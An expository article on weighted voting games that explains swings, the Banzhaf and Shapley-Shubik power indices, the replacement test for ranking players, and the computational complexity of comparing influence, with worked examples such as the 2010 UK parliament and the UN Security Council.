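# Comparing the influence of players in weighted voting games: methods, power indices and computational complexity

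## Weights, influence and the questions to be answered

A weighted voting game is a mathematical model of a yes-or-no vote in which the voters hold different numbers of votes. A proposal passes when the votes in favour reach a fixed number, the quota. Shareholders vote this way in a company. Parties in a parliament do too when every member follows the party line, since each party then acts as a single voter with as many votes as it has seats. Mathematicians, political scientists and lawyers have studied such rules since the 1940s to find out how much influence each voter has over the outcome. A voter's influence is often far from proportional to their number of votes.

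### Why votes are not influence

Suppose three players hold 8, 7 and 2 votes and the quota is 9, a game usually written [9; 8, 7, 2]. No player can reach 9 alone, but any two can, since the pairs hold 15, 10 and 9 votes. The player with 2 votes therefore needs exactly one partner, as does the player with 8. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008) use this game in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* to show that players with very different weights can have exactly the same influence on the result.

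The same thing happens in real parliaments. *More on weighthed voting games* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC), uses the British election of May 2010 as its example. The Conservatives won 307 seats, Labour 258, the Liberal Democrats 57 and the remaining parties 28. A majority was 326. The Conservatives could reach it with either Labour or the Liberal Democrats. Without the Conservatives, a majority required Labour, the Liberal Democrats and some of the small parties. Labour had more than four times as many seats as the Liberal Democrats, yet any group of the other parties that could reach a majority by adding Labour could also reach it by adding the Liberal Democrats.

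Players' vote totals sometimes do reflect their power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, examined the thirteen-state game Martin had in mind, [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1], and found that each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its number of seats. To tell whether weights reflect power in a given game, one has to examine which combinations of players reach the quota, not just the list of weights.

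### Games, coalitions and swings

Let N be the set of players and n their number. A coalition is any subset of N, which we can think of as the players who vote yes. A simple game is any yes/no voting rule that sorts coalitions into winning and losing ones such that the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Let v(S) = 1 if the coalition S wins and v(S) = 0 if it loses.

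A weighted voting game is a simple game that can be described by a quota q and a weight for each player, w₁ to wₙ, where a coalition wins exactly when its weights add up to at least q. A rule that requires more than half of 100 votes has a quota of 51, not 50, because a coalition that exactly meets the quota wins.

Some voting rules that never mention weights can still be written as weighted games. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine yes votes and no veto from the five permanent members. If abstentions are ignored, as in Napel's *Voting Power* (2017), this rule is a weighted game with quota 39, in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each other member has weight 1. The five permanent members and any four others total exactly 39, while all the members except one permanent member total only 38. The qualified majority rule of the Council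 of the European Union, however, is a simple game that no single list of weights reproduces.

Any game that can be represented by a list of weights can also be represented by other lists. The UPC slides note that [5; 3, 3] and [2; 1, 1] are the same game, because in both only the two players together can win. Likewise, [9; 8, 7, 2] is the same game as [2; 1, 1, 1]. A sensible measure of influence should therefore depend only on which coalitions win, not on the weights used to represent the game.

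A game with five players will serve as the standard example. The players A, B, C, D and E hold 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, 100 in all, and the quota is 51:

[51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]

A winning coalition is minimal if it loses when any one member leaves. The five minimal winning coalitions in this game are AB, with 55 votes, and ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE, with 65 each. They determine the whole game, since a coalition wins exactly when it contains one of them. ABC, for instance, wins with 70 votes but is not minimal, because A and B still win without C.

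A swing for player i is a coalition without i that loses, but wins once i joins. The coalition of A alone is a swing for B, since 35 votes lose and 55 win. It is not a swing for C, because A and C have only 50. A player with no swings is a dummy, whose vote never changes the outcome. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008) gives an equivalent test, that a dummy belongs to no minimal winning coalition. If i has a swing, we can add i to it and then remove other members one at a time for as long as the coalition still wins. This leaves a minimal winning coalition containing i, because even the original coalition loses without i.

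The weights do not always make it obvious which players are dummies, and a small change in the rule can create or remove one. Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, describe a family of games with n players in which everyone has weight 10 except the last player, who has weight 1, and the quota is 5n − 4, just over half the total. With four players this is [16; 10, 10, 10, 1]. Any two large players win, but one large player and the small player have only 11 votes, so the small player is a dummy. With five players it is [21; 10, 10, 10, 10, 1]. Two large players are now one vote short, and the small player can supply that vote. Any three players win and no two do, so the small player has as much influence as each of the others.

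### The Banzhaf index

Swings suggest an obvious way to put a number on influence, which is to count them. The number of coalitions that do not contain player i is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the Banzhaf index is the fraction of these that are swings:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when T is a swing for i and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of swings. If each of the other players tosses a fair coin to vote yes or no, β is the probability that player i's vote decides the result.

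In the five-player game, each player can join 16 coalitions of the other four, including the empty one. A, with 35 votes, has a swing whenever the others in the coalition hold between 16 and 50 votes. This is true of 11 coalitions, all except the empty one, the three that consist of a single small player, and the one that contains all four others. B has a swing when the others hold between 31 and 50 votes, as they do in five coalitions: A alone, A with any one of the small players, and the three small players together. For C the range is 36 to 50, which gives three coalitions: A with D, A with E, and B with D and E. D and E also have three swings each. The index values are therefore 11/16 for A, 5/16 for B and 3/16 for each small player.

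These values add up to 25/16, not 1. To get shares, each player's swings are divided by the total swings of all players, which gives the normalised Banzhaf index. Here that is 11/25, 5/25 and 3/25, or 0.44, 0.20 and 0.12. The original version is then called the absolute index. Within one game, both versions give the players the same order and proportions, because normalising divides every value by the same number. But the normalised figure is no longer a probability, and Napel advises care in using it. The difference matters when comparing games, since the divisor changes from one game to the next.

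The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed the idea behind the index in 1946, defining a voter's power as the amount by which the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In 1952 he doubled that quantity, which gives exactly the absolute index above. A player with index β therefore has a ½ + β/2 chance of being on the winning side under random voting: about 84% for A in the five-player game, 59% for C, and 50% for any dummy. Researchers then largely forgot Penrose's work. The American lawyer John Banzhaf independently arrived at the same approach in 1965, while criticising weighted voting as a way to meet the Supreme Court's "one person, one vote" rulings. As Felsenthal and Machover point out, Banzhaf's first paper contains only the raw count of swings. Banzhaf disclaims there any assumption about how likely the various combinations are, so the paper has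 no reason to give them all equal weight.

### The Shapley-Shubik index

The other leading index came from game theory. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) as a way to judge a committee's rules in advance. They observed that people who revise a legislature can usually predict the effect only very roughly, and may introduce a bias that nobody intended.

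Suppose that n players join a coalition one at a time, in some order. The player whose arrival turns it from losing to winning is pivotal. The Shapley-Shubik index of player i is the share of all n! orders in which i is pivotal. In the original interpretation, the most enthusiastic supporters of a proposal join first. The pivotal player is then the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the proposal needs, and so the one who can hold out for concessions.

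To turn this into a formula, take a swing T for player i that has s members. Player i is pivotal in every order in which the members of T come first, in any sequence, then i, then everyone else in any sequence. There are s!(n − s − 1)! such orders. Adding up over all swings gives

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big], \qquad s = |T|$$

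The values always add up to 1, because every order has exactly one pivotal player.

With five players there are 120 orders. A swing with one member accounts for 1! × 3! = 6 of them, a swing with two members for 2! × 2! = 4, and a swing with three members for 3! × 1! = 6. A has one swing with one member, six with two and four with three, which makes 6 + 24 + 24 = 54 orders, or 0.45 of the total. The full results follow.

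| Player | Votes | Swings of size 1, 2, 3 | All swings | Banzhaf, absolute | Banzhaf, normalised | Pivotal orders (of 120) | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 1, 6, 4 | 11 | 0.6875 | 0.44 | 54 | 0.45 |
| B | 20 | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 0.3125 | 0.20 | 24 | 0.20 |
| C, D, E (each) | 15 | 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.1875 | 0.12 | 14 | 0.117 |

Both indices start from the same swings and differ only in how much each swing counts. Dubey and Shapley, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, called them comparable but not equivalent. The gap between them is small in this game but can be wider in others.

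Neither index takes account of who the players are, so two parties that would never vote together still count as a possible pair. Napel describes the approach as a priori, meaning that it concerns the influence players get from the rule alone, without information about their preferences, alliances or powers of persuasion. It may therefore be a poor guide to any particular vote, but it suits questions about the rule, such as who gains from a change to it.

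### Four comparisons

The question of who has more influence can mean several things, and the work involved varies enormously.

To find out only which of two players in the same weighted voting game is more influential, if either is, one can compare their weights without computing a power index. A player with more votes can replace a player with fewer in any winning coalition without lowering the total, so the player with more votes is at least as influential.

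A player with more votes may not have more influence, as the example of the players with 8 and 2 votes showed. To prove that one player has more influence than another, one has to find a group of other players that wins with the first and loses with the second. In the five-player game, C and D form such a group for A and B, because they have 65 votes with A and only 50 with B. Player A alone is enough to prove that B has more influence than C, with 55 votes alongside B and 50 alongside C. With five players, finding such a group takes a few seconds. With fifty, there may be no quick way to find one or to be sure that none exists.

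Measuring how much more influence one player has than another does require an index. A has 1.75 times as many votes as B, but 2.2 times the Banzhaf index and 2.25 times the Shapley-Shubik index. B has a third more votes than C, but its Banzhaf index is about 67% higher and its Shapley-Shubik index about 71% higher. The same player leads on both indices, but the size of the lead differs, so anyone reporting it should say which index they used.

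Finally, one may want to compare the same player under two rules. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra give the examples of an airline choosing which alliance to join and a European Union member state comparing two proposed voting schemes. Weights do not help with this comparison. In the games of Matsui and Matsui, the small player has a weight of 1 whether there are four players or five. Its absolute Banzhaf index is 0 with four players and 3/8 with five, while that of each large player falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

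### How hard the comparisons are

The games so far are small enough to work out by hand, but each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. In a game with 51 players, such as the American Electoral College with every state voting as a bloc, there are 2⁵⁰ coalitions of the others to check for each player, or about a thousand trillion. Computational complexity theory addresses whether one can avoid checking them all. It classifies problems by how the work grows with the length of the input, which for a weighted voting game is the list of weights and the quota, written in digits.

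A yes/no problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Below, "fast" means within this limit. Deciding whether a player has a veto is in P, because it only requires adding up the other players' weights and checking whether they fall short of the quota.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Deciding whether a player has a swing is one of these problems, because finding a swing may take a long search, but anybody can confirm a given one with two additions. Lance Fortnow gives a more familiar example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of that size. A problem is NP-complete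 if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent in this way, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Matsui and Matsui prove that two questions about weighted voting games are NP-complete: whether a given player is not a dummy, and whether the two largest players differ in influence.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the counting version of NP. The task is to say how many solutions there are, where NP asks only whether there is one. Counting a player's swings is a problem of this kind, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Computing either index exactly for a player in a weighted voting game is #P-complete.

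PP is the class of yes/no problems in which the question is whether more than half of all possible candidates are solutions. It contains all of NP, even though its problems don't require an exact count. A problem in PP is PP-complete if every other problem in PP can be translated into it. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that deciding which of two weighted voting games gives a player the higher index is PP-complete for both the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices.

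These results concern methods that must handle weights of any length, so they do not rule out fast methods for small weights. A pseudo-polynomial method is fast when the weights and quota are small numbers and slow when they have many digits. Its work grows with the quota, so each extra digit in the quota multiplies the work by about ten. Such methods exist for both indices, and they count how many coalitions reach each possible total weight instead of listing the coalitions. The Electoral College game with the weights of the 1990s has a quota of only 270, but 51,476,401,254,318 minimal winning coalitions. Matsui and Matsui report that a program of this type calculated every state's indices in a few minutes on an ordinary engineering workstation of the time.

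All the hardness results also rule out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, that is, only if some problem in NP has no fast method. That assumption is enough to rule out fast exact methods for the #P-complete and PP-complete problems too, since a fast method for any of them would solve every problem in NP. The further belief that counting is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems needs a stronger assumption. Most complexity theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow described it as the biggest open problem in mathematics and did not expect to live to see a proof. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled an algebraic counterpart of the question, but P ≠ NP remains open because computing with additions and multiplications alone may be much weaker than computing in general, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).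 Even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the voting games that arise in practice.

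## Deciding which of two players has more influence

Comparing two players in the same game is the easiest of the four comparisons, because "more influence" can be defined using only which coalitions win, without a power index.

### The replacement test

Player i is at least as influential as player j if i can replace j in any winning coalition that lacks i and the coalition still wins. In symbols, for every coalition S that contains neither of them,

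$$v(S \cup \{j\}) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; v(S \cup \{i\}) = 1$$

In practice it is enough to check the minimal winning coalitions, because every winning coalition that includes j contains a minimal one. If the minimal coalition includes j and still wins after the exchange, so does the larger one. If it does not include j, the larger coalition wins even without j, so it also wins after the exchange.

In the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] with players A to E, the minimal winning coalitions that contain C but not B are ACD and ACE. Replacing C with B gives ABD and ABE, which both win with 70 votes, so B is at least as influential as C. The only minimal winning coalition that contains B but not C is AB. Replacing B with C gives AC, which loses with 50 votes, so B is strictly more influential than C.

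A separating coalition T separates player i from player j in i's favour if it contains neither of them, wins if i joins and loses if j joins. For example, the coalition of A alone separates B from C in B's favour. If no coalition separates two players in either direction, they are equally influential and can swap places in any coalition without changing whether it wins, as C, D and E can. If one coalition separates i from j in i's favour and another separates them in j's favour, the two players are incomparable under this test.

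A player with a veto is at least as influential as every other player, because every winning coalition includes that player. Every player is at least as influential as a dummy, because a winning coalition that includes a dummy would also win without it.

The test is older than the Banzhaf index. Maschler and Peleg trace it to John Isbell, who called it "replacement", and his paper *A class of simple games* (1958). Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A characterization, existence proof and dimension bounds for the kernel*, extended the idea from yes/no games to games in which a coalition can earn any amount. They called the relation desirability because a group choosing between two additional partners would prefer the more desirable one. Alan Taylor and William Zwicker used the phrase "desirability relations" in the subtitle of their book *Simple Games* (1999), while Diffo Lambo and Moulen (2000),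 in *Quel pouvoir mesure-t-on dans un jeu de vote ?*, call the same idea Taylor's influence relation. Einy and Haimanko (2026), in *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, still define it as above and credit both Isbell and Maschler and Peleg.

The relation must also be transitive to produce a ranking: if i is at least as influential as j, and j at least as influential as k, then i must be at least as influential as k. Maschler and Peleg prove that it is. Take a coalition S without i and k such that S ∪ {k} wins. If j is not in S, then j can replace k and i can then replace j, so S ∪ {i} wins. If j is in S, then i can first replace j in S ∪ {k}. Since j is now outside the coalition, j can replace k, which gives the winning coalition S ∪ {i}.

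### What the weights settle

In a weighted voting game the test takes one line. Suppose that i has at least as many votes as j, and that S ∪ {j} wins. Then

$$w(S) + w_i \;\ge\; w(S) + w_j \;\ge\; q$$

so S ∪ {i} wins too. The heavier player is always at least as influential, and players with equal weights are equally influential. No two players in a weighted game are ever incomparable, which makes every weighted game a complete game, meaning a simple game in which the test can rank any two players.

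Sorting the weights therefore ranks the players by influence, which takes no noticeable time even for the Electoral College. The ranking is weak, meaning that a lighter player never has more influence than a heavier one but may have the same amount. Deciding whether two players are tied is NP-complete in general.

Two lists of weights for the same game can put players in different orders. For example, [9; 8, 7, 2] and [9; 2, 7, 8] are the same game, since in both a coalition wins exactly when it has at least two players. Such lists can differ only in how they order equally influential players, because a player who is strictly more influential than another has more votes in every list that represents the game.

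Maschler and Peleg show that weights can always be chosen so that equally influential players have equal weights. Their method keeps the quota and gives every player in a group of equally influential players the group's average weight. In [9; 8, 7, 2], each player then has weight 17/3, so any two players have 34/3 and win, while one player alone still loses. The method works because swapping equally influential players never changes whether a coalition wins. A winning coalition reaches the quota after every such swap and therefore on average, while a losing coalition stays below the quota after every swap and therefore on average. However, calculating these weights requires already knowing which players are equally influential.

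### Measuring the gap

Most of the swings of i and j cancel out, so the difference in their influence depends only on the separating coalitions. Measuring this difference does not require computing an index for each player separately.

Let T be any coalition of players other than i and j. Player i may have a swing at T and another at T ∪ {j}. Together these contribute

$$\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big] + \big[v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\big]$$

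to i's total. Player j's contribution is the same expression with i and j exchanged. When we subtract one from the other, v(T) and v(T ∪ {i, j}) cancel, which leaves

$$2\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\big]$$

If i is at least as influential as j, the bracket is 1 when T is a separating coalition and 0 otherwise. Each separating coalition thus gives i two swings and j none, and every other T gives them the same number. If there are m separating coalitions, i has 2m more swings than j.

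In a weighted game with whole-number weights, we can recognise a separating coalition by its total weight. T must reach the quota with i's votes and fall at least one vote short with j's:

$$q - w_i \;\le\; w(T) \;\le\; q - w_j - 1$$

The range contains exactly wᵢ − wⱼ whole numbers, so a bigger difference in votes means it covers more possible totals. The comparison depends on how many coalitions of the other players have a total in that range.

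Dividing 2m by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives the difference between the absolute Banzhaf indices:

$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \frac{m}{2^{\,n-2}}$$

There are 2ⁿ⁻² coalitions of the other players, so this is the share of them that would win if i joined but lose if j joined instead. If each of the other players tosses a fair coin to vote yes or no, it is also the probability that the proposal would pass if i voted yes and j voted no, but fail if their votes were swapped.

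For the Shapley-Shubik index, a swing of size s counts for s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. If T has t members, then i's two swings have sizes t and t + 1, and their weights add up to

$$\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)! + (t+1)!\,(n-t-2)!}{n!} = \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!\,\big[(n-t-1)+(t+1)\big]}{n!} = \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}$$

since the square bracket equals n. The difference between the two indices is the sum of these terms over the separating coalitions:

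$$\varphi_i - \varphi_j = \sum_{T \text{ separating}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}, \qquad t = |T|$$

This formula is also a probability. If the other n − 2 players are put in a random order and a marker is inserted at a random place among them, the formula gives the chance that the players in front of the marker form a separating coalition.

In the five-player game, a coalition that separates A (35 votes) from B (20 votes) must have between 51 − 35 = 16 and 51 − 20 − 1 = 30 votes. C, D and E have 15 votes each, so only the three pairs of these players qualify. A therefore has 2 × 3 = 6 more swings than B, which matches 11 − 5. Each pair adds 2! × 1!/4! = 1/12 to the difference between A's and B's Shapley-Shubik indices, for a total of 1/4, which matches 0.45 − 0.20.

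| Pair | Votes T must have | Separating coalitions | Difference in swings | Difference in Banzhaf index | Difference in Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16 to 30 | CD, CE, DE | 11 − 5 = 6 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| B and C | 31 to 35 | A | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| A and C | 16 to 35 | B, BD, BE, DE | 11 − 3 = 8 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

Counting winning coalitions gives another check on the swing counts. Freixas (2011) notes in *Ordinal equivalence of power indices* that a player's swings equal twice the number of winning coalitions that contain the player, minus the number of all winning coalitions. Each winning coalition without the player still wins when the player joins, and the remaining winning coalitions that contain the player are the swings. The five-player game has 13 winning coalitions, of which 12 contain A, 9 contain B and 8 contain C, so A has 24 − 13 = 11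 swings, B has 18 − 13 = 5 and C has 16 − 13 = 3.

The range can sometimes settle a comparison even when some weights are unknown. For example, Labour and the Liberal Democrats were equally influential after the British election of 2010, however the small parties divided their 28 seats. A separating coalition would have needed between 326 − 258 = 68 and 326 − 57 − 1 = 268 seats. No coalition of the other parties was in this range, since they had at most 28 seats without the Conservatives and at least 307 with them.

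The formulas also make larger games manageable when many players have the same weight. In the Security Council, the quota is 39, and permanent members have weight 7 and elected members weight 1. A coalition that separates a permanent member from an elected one must have a weight between 32 and 37. It must include the other four permanent members, because three of them and all nine remaining elected members have a total weight of only 30. The four permanent members supply 28, so the coalition also needs at least four elected members. Of the 8,192 possible coalitions, 382 meet these conditions, so the permanent member has 764 more swings and its Banzhaf index is higher by about 0.047.

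The Shapley-Shubik difference is about 0.194, because that index gives much more weight to very large coalitions, and these separating coalitions have between 8 and 13 members. The fifteen values add up to 1, so this difference implies values of about 0.196 for each permanent member and 0.002 for each elected one. Both indices rank the permanent members first, but the gaps they give are very different.

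### Why both indices give the same order

The two indices agree about direction because, in both formulas, every separating coalition adds a positive amount to the difference and nothing else contributes. If i is strictly more influential than j, at least one such coalition exists, so i has the higher Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices. If the two players are equally influential, both differences are zero. In a complete game, one of these two cases holds for every pair, so both indices rank all the players in the same order as the replacement test, ties included.

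Maschler and Peleg give part of this result when they remark that the Shapley value, of which the Shapley-Shubik index is a special case, is always higher for a strictly more desirable player. Freixas credits Allingham (1975) with noticing that the two indices behave alike in weighted games. Tomiyama (1987), in *On ordinal equivalence of power indices in simple games*, proved that they always rank the players of a weighted game the same way, as they also do in any simple game with at most five players. Tomiyama had practical applications in mind, many of which require only knowing who has more power. If the indices agree on that, either can be used.

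The argument requires only that the test can rank i and j, not that the game has weights, so *Ordinal equivalence of power notions in voting games* (Diffo Lambo and Moulen, 2002) extended the result to all complete games. The paper uses the equivalent term "swap robust", which means that exchanging one player for another between two winning coalitions never makes both lose. The two properties are equivalent because if i and j are incomparable, some T wins with i and loses with j, while some U wins with j and loses with i. Exchanging i and j between the winning coalitions T ∪ {i} and U ∪ {j} then makes both lose. Conversely, any exchange that makes both coalitions lose shows that the two players are incomparable.

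Diffo Lambo and Moulen prove that the replacement test and the two indices all order the players the same way if and only if the game is complete. The "only if" half is easy to prove, because an index assigns a number to every player and so ranks every pair, while the test leaves incomparable players unranked. In a game that is not complete, the two indices may agree or disagree with each other.

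Some complete games cannot be represented by any list of weights. Maschler and Peleg report an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann with eight players, numbered 1 to 8 in descending order of influence. The winning coalitions are {1, 4, 5, 8}, {2, 3, 6, 7}, any coalition formed from these by replacing members with more influential players, and any coalition containing one of these. If the game had weights, all eight players together would have at least twice the quota, because {1, 4, 5, 8} and {2, 3, 6, 7} both win and have no members in common. But {1, 2, 7, 8} and {3, 4, 5, 6} both lose and together include every player, so the total would also have to be less than twice the quota. Aziz cites a game of this kind with only six players.

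Real voting rules can also be complete without being weighted. Freixas gives the example of the European Union's rules after its enlargements to 25 and 27 members, under which a coalition had to meet three quotas at once, each with its own list of weights. All three lists put the member states in the same order. A state that is at least as heavy as another in every list can replace it in a winning coalition, and the coalition will still meet all three quotas. The game is therefore complete, and both indices rank the states in the same order.

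*On the ordinal equivalence of the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley power indices* (Freixas, Marciniak and Pons, 2012) extends the result to the Johnston index, which divides the credit for each winning coalition among the members whose departure would make it lose. It also proves that all three indices rank the players in the same order in a somewhat larger class of games, called semicomplete. Anyone who only needs the order of the players in a weighted game can therefore use any of the three.

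### Ordering the players from the minimal winning coalitions

Some games are given as a list of minimal winning coalitions, without weights. Counting how many of these coalitions each player belongs to can rank the players in the wrong order. In the five-player game the list is AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE. B appears twice and C three times, although B is strictly more influential. The Holler index, which is a player's share of all these memberships, therefore gives B 2/15 and C 3/15. The Deegan-Packel index, which counts each membership in inverse proportion to the size of the coalition, also ranks C higher, at 0.183 against 0.15 for B. Freixas suggests discarding such indices if one regards the replacement test as binding.

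The correct method is to count the memberships separately for each size of coalition.

| Player | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, D, E (each) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One player is strictly more influential than another if it has the higher count at the smallest coalition size where their counts differ. If the counts never differ, the players are tied. B is more influential than C because B has one coalition at size 2 and C has none, even though C leads at size 3. A is more influential than B because they are level at size 2 and A leads at size 3. C, D and E have identical rows, so they are tied.

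Aziz traces the rule to Robert Winder's 1962 thesis on threshold logic, the study of electronic switches that work like weighted votes. M. Hilliard pointed out in 1983 that the rule could rank the players of a weighted voting game, and Aziz extended it to all complete games.

To see why it works, suppose that i is strictly more influential than j, and let T be a smallest separating coalition, with k − 1 members. Then T ∪ {i} is a minimal winning coalition of size k. It loses without i, because T ∪ {j} loses. It also loses without any other member x, since otherwise T without x would be a smaller separating coalition. Replacing i with j gives T ∪ {j}, which loses, so T ∪ {i} has no counterpart among the minimal winning coalitions containing j.

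For coalitions smaller than k, no group of other players separates i from j, so the two are interchangeable and belong to equally many minimal winning coalitions of each size. At size k, replacing j with i turns every minimal winning coalition that contains j but not i into one that contains i but not j. The new coalition is minimal, because if it still won without one of its members, some coalition smaller than T would separate i from j. So i belongs to at least as many minimal winning coalitions of size k as j, plus T ∪ {i}. The counts therefore first differ at size k, where i has the higher one.

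The proof also gives the size of the smallest separating coalition. B and C first differ at size 2, so one player, A, is enough to separate them. A and B first differ at size 3, so separating them takes two players, such as C and D.

Aziz's algorithm first checks that the game is complete, using a method published by Kazuhisa Makino in 2002, then counts the memberships and sorts the players one size at a time. Its running time grows in proportion to n|Wᵐ| + n² log n, where |Wᵐ| is the number of minimal winning coalitions. The first term covers the check and the counting, which go through the whole list of these coalitions. The second covers the sorting, which takes at most n rounds of about n log n steps each. *Algorithmic and complexity aspects of simple coalitional games*, Aziz's 2009 thesis, also notes that Makino's method already produces an order of the players but doesn't show which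 of them are tied, so the counts are needed to identify ties.

Ranking players by influence is much easier than computing their power indices. Given a list of minimal winning coalitions, ranking the players takes little more time than reading the list, but Aziz proves that computing their Banzhaf indices is #P-complete. The list can be enormous, as it is for the Electoral College, and in such games it is better to sort the players by weight.

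The completeness check is essential because the counting rule orders players even when they are not comparable. Every simple game with three or fewer players is complete, but Aziz gives an example with four that is not. A coalition wins if it reaches 10 votes under both of two lists of weights, (10, 9, 1, 0) and (9, 10, 0, 1). The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Players 1 and 2 each belong to two of them, so the rule would rank them equally. They are not comparable, however, because player 4 wins with player 1 but not with player 2, and player 3 wins with player 2 but not with player 1. If two players are comparable, the rule compares them correctly even in a game that is not complete, because the proof assumes only that those two players are comparable.

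The difficulty of the check depends on how the game is described. The check is fast given a list of minimal winning coalitions. For a rule that combines several lists of weights, Aziz proves that deciding whether the game is complete is NP-hard, although the game is complete if all the lists rank the players in the same order.

Other researchers have continued to work on rankings by size. *Hierarchy of Players in Swap Robust Voting Games* presents a similar method for complete games that uses only the minimal winning coalitions. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) looks for rankings that respect strict desirability when coalitions can have more than two levels of success. Fritz and Moretti (2026), in *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings*, study a ranking that counts all the successful coalitions a player belongs to, not just the minimal ones, and gives priority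 to the smallest. It never ranks a player below someone they can always replace, and it needs no completeness check. But computing it from the minimal winning coalitions requires combining them in every possible way, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

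## Checking whether a larger weight makes any difference

Sorting players by weight shows who might have more influence, but a heavier player i has more influence than a lighter player j only if some coalition of the other players would win with i and lose with j. This happens when the coalition's total weight is from q − wᵢ to q − wⱼ − 1.

Whether a larger weight makes any difference depends on the quota as well as the weights. In the five-player game, B has 20 votes and C has 15, so a separating coalition, which wins if B joins but not if C does, must have between q − 20 and q − 16 votes. A, D and E can together make totals of 0, 15, 30, 35, 50 or 65. At a quota of 51 the range is 31 to 35, and A's 35 votes fall within it, so B has more influence than C. At a quota of 60 the range is 40 to 44, which contains none of the totals, so B's five extra votes make no difference. At a quota of 67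 the range is 47 to 51. A and D together have 50 votes, so B again has more influence than C.

Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues prove in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* that whoever sets the quota can always make all players equal, or put a chosen player strictly ahead of every lighter one. Setting the quota to the smallest weight makes all players equal because each can win alone. Setting it to the chosen player's weight puts that player ahead because they can win alone and lighter players cannot. But some lists of weights produce a tie at every quota. If there are at least three players and each outweighs all the lighter ones combined, as with weights 4, 2 and 1, two of the three lightest are always tied. With a quota of 5, the players with 2 and 1 are tied because each needs the player with 4 to win, and either one is enough. With a quota of 6, the players with 4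 and 2 both have a veto, and the player with 1 is a dummy.

Checking every group of players works in small games, but larger games need a faster method. Whether a general one exists depends on whether there is a fast way to tell if a list of numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums, which is an old problem.

### The partition problem

Given a list of positive whole numbers with an even total, can we split it into two groups with equal sums? For the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 the answer is yes, since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. For 4, 3, 3 the answer is no, because the total is 10 and no group of these numbers adds up to 5.

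This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed split is easy to check by adding up one side, but no known method finds one quickly for every list. According to *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Mertens, 2003), partition is the only one of the six basic NP-complete problems in Garey and Johnson's standard textbook that deals with numbers, so researchers often use it to prove that other problems about numbers are hard.

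Simple, quick methods can miss a perfect split even when the list is short. Mertens gives 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 as an example. If we go through the numbers from largest to smallest and always add the next one to the smaller group, we get 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 and 7 + 6 = 13. A cleverer method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to putting them on opposite sides, and gives 16 and 14. Such near misses may be good enough for dividing work between two machines, but they are no use for detecting a separating coalition if the range contains only one possible total.

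### Does a player with one vote have any influence?

*NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui, 1998; published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2001) reduces the partition problem to two questions about voting games. Each reduction quickly converts any list of numbers into a game for which the answer is yes if and only if the list splits evenly. A fast method for answering either question would therefore also solve the partition problem quickly.

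The simpler recipe concerns dummies. Let the numbers on the list be a₁ to aₖ, with total M. Give one player each number as a weight, add one more player with a single vote, and set the quota at M/2 + 1:

$$\left[\tfrac{M}{2}+1;\; a_1, \dots, a_k, 1\right]$$

The extra player has a swing only if some group of the others is exactly one vote short of winning. Such a group has a total weight of M/2, so the others can be split into two groups of equal weight.

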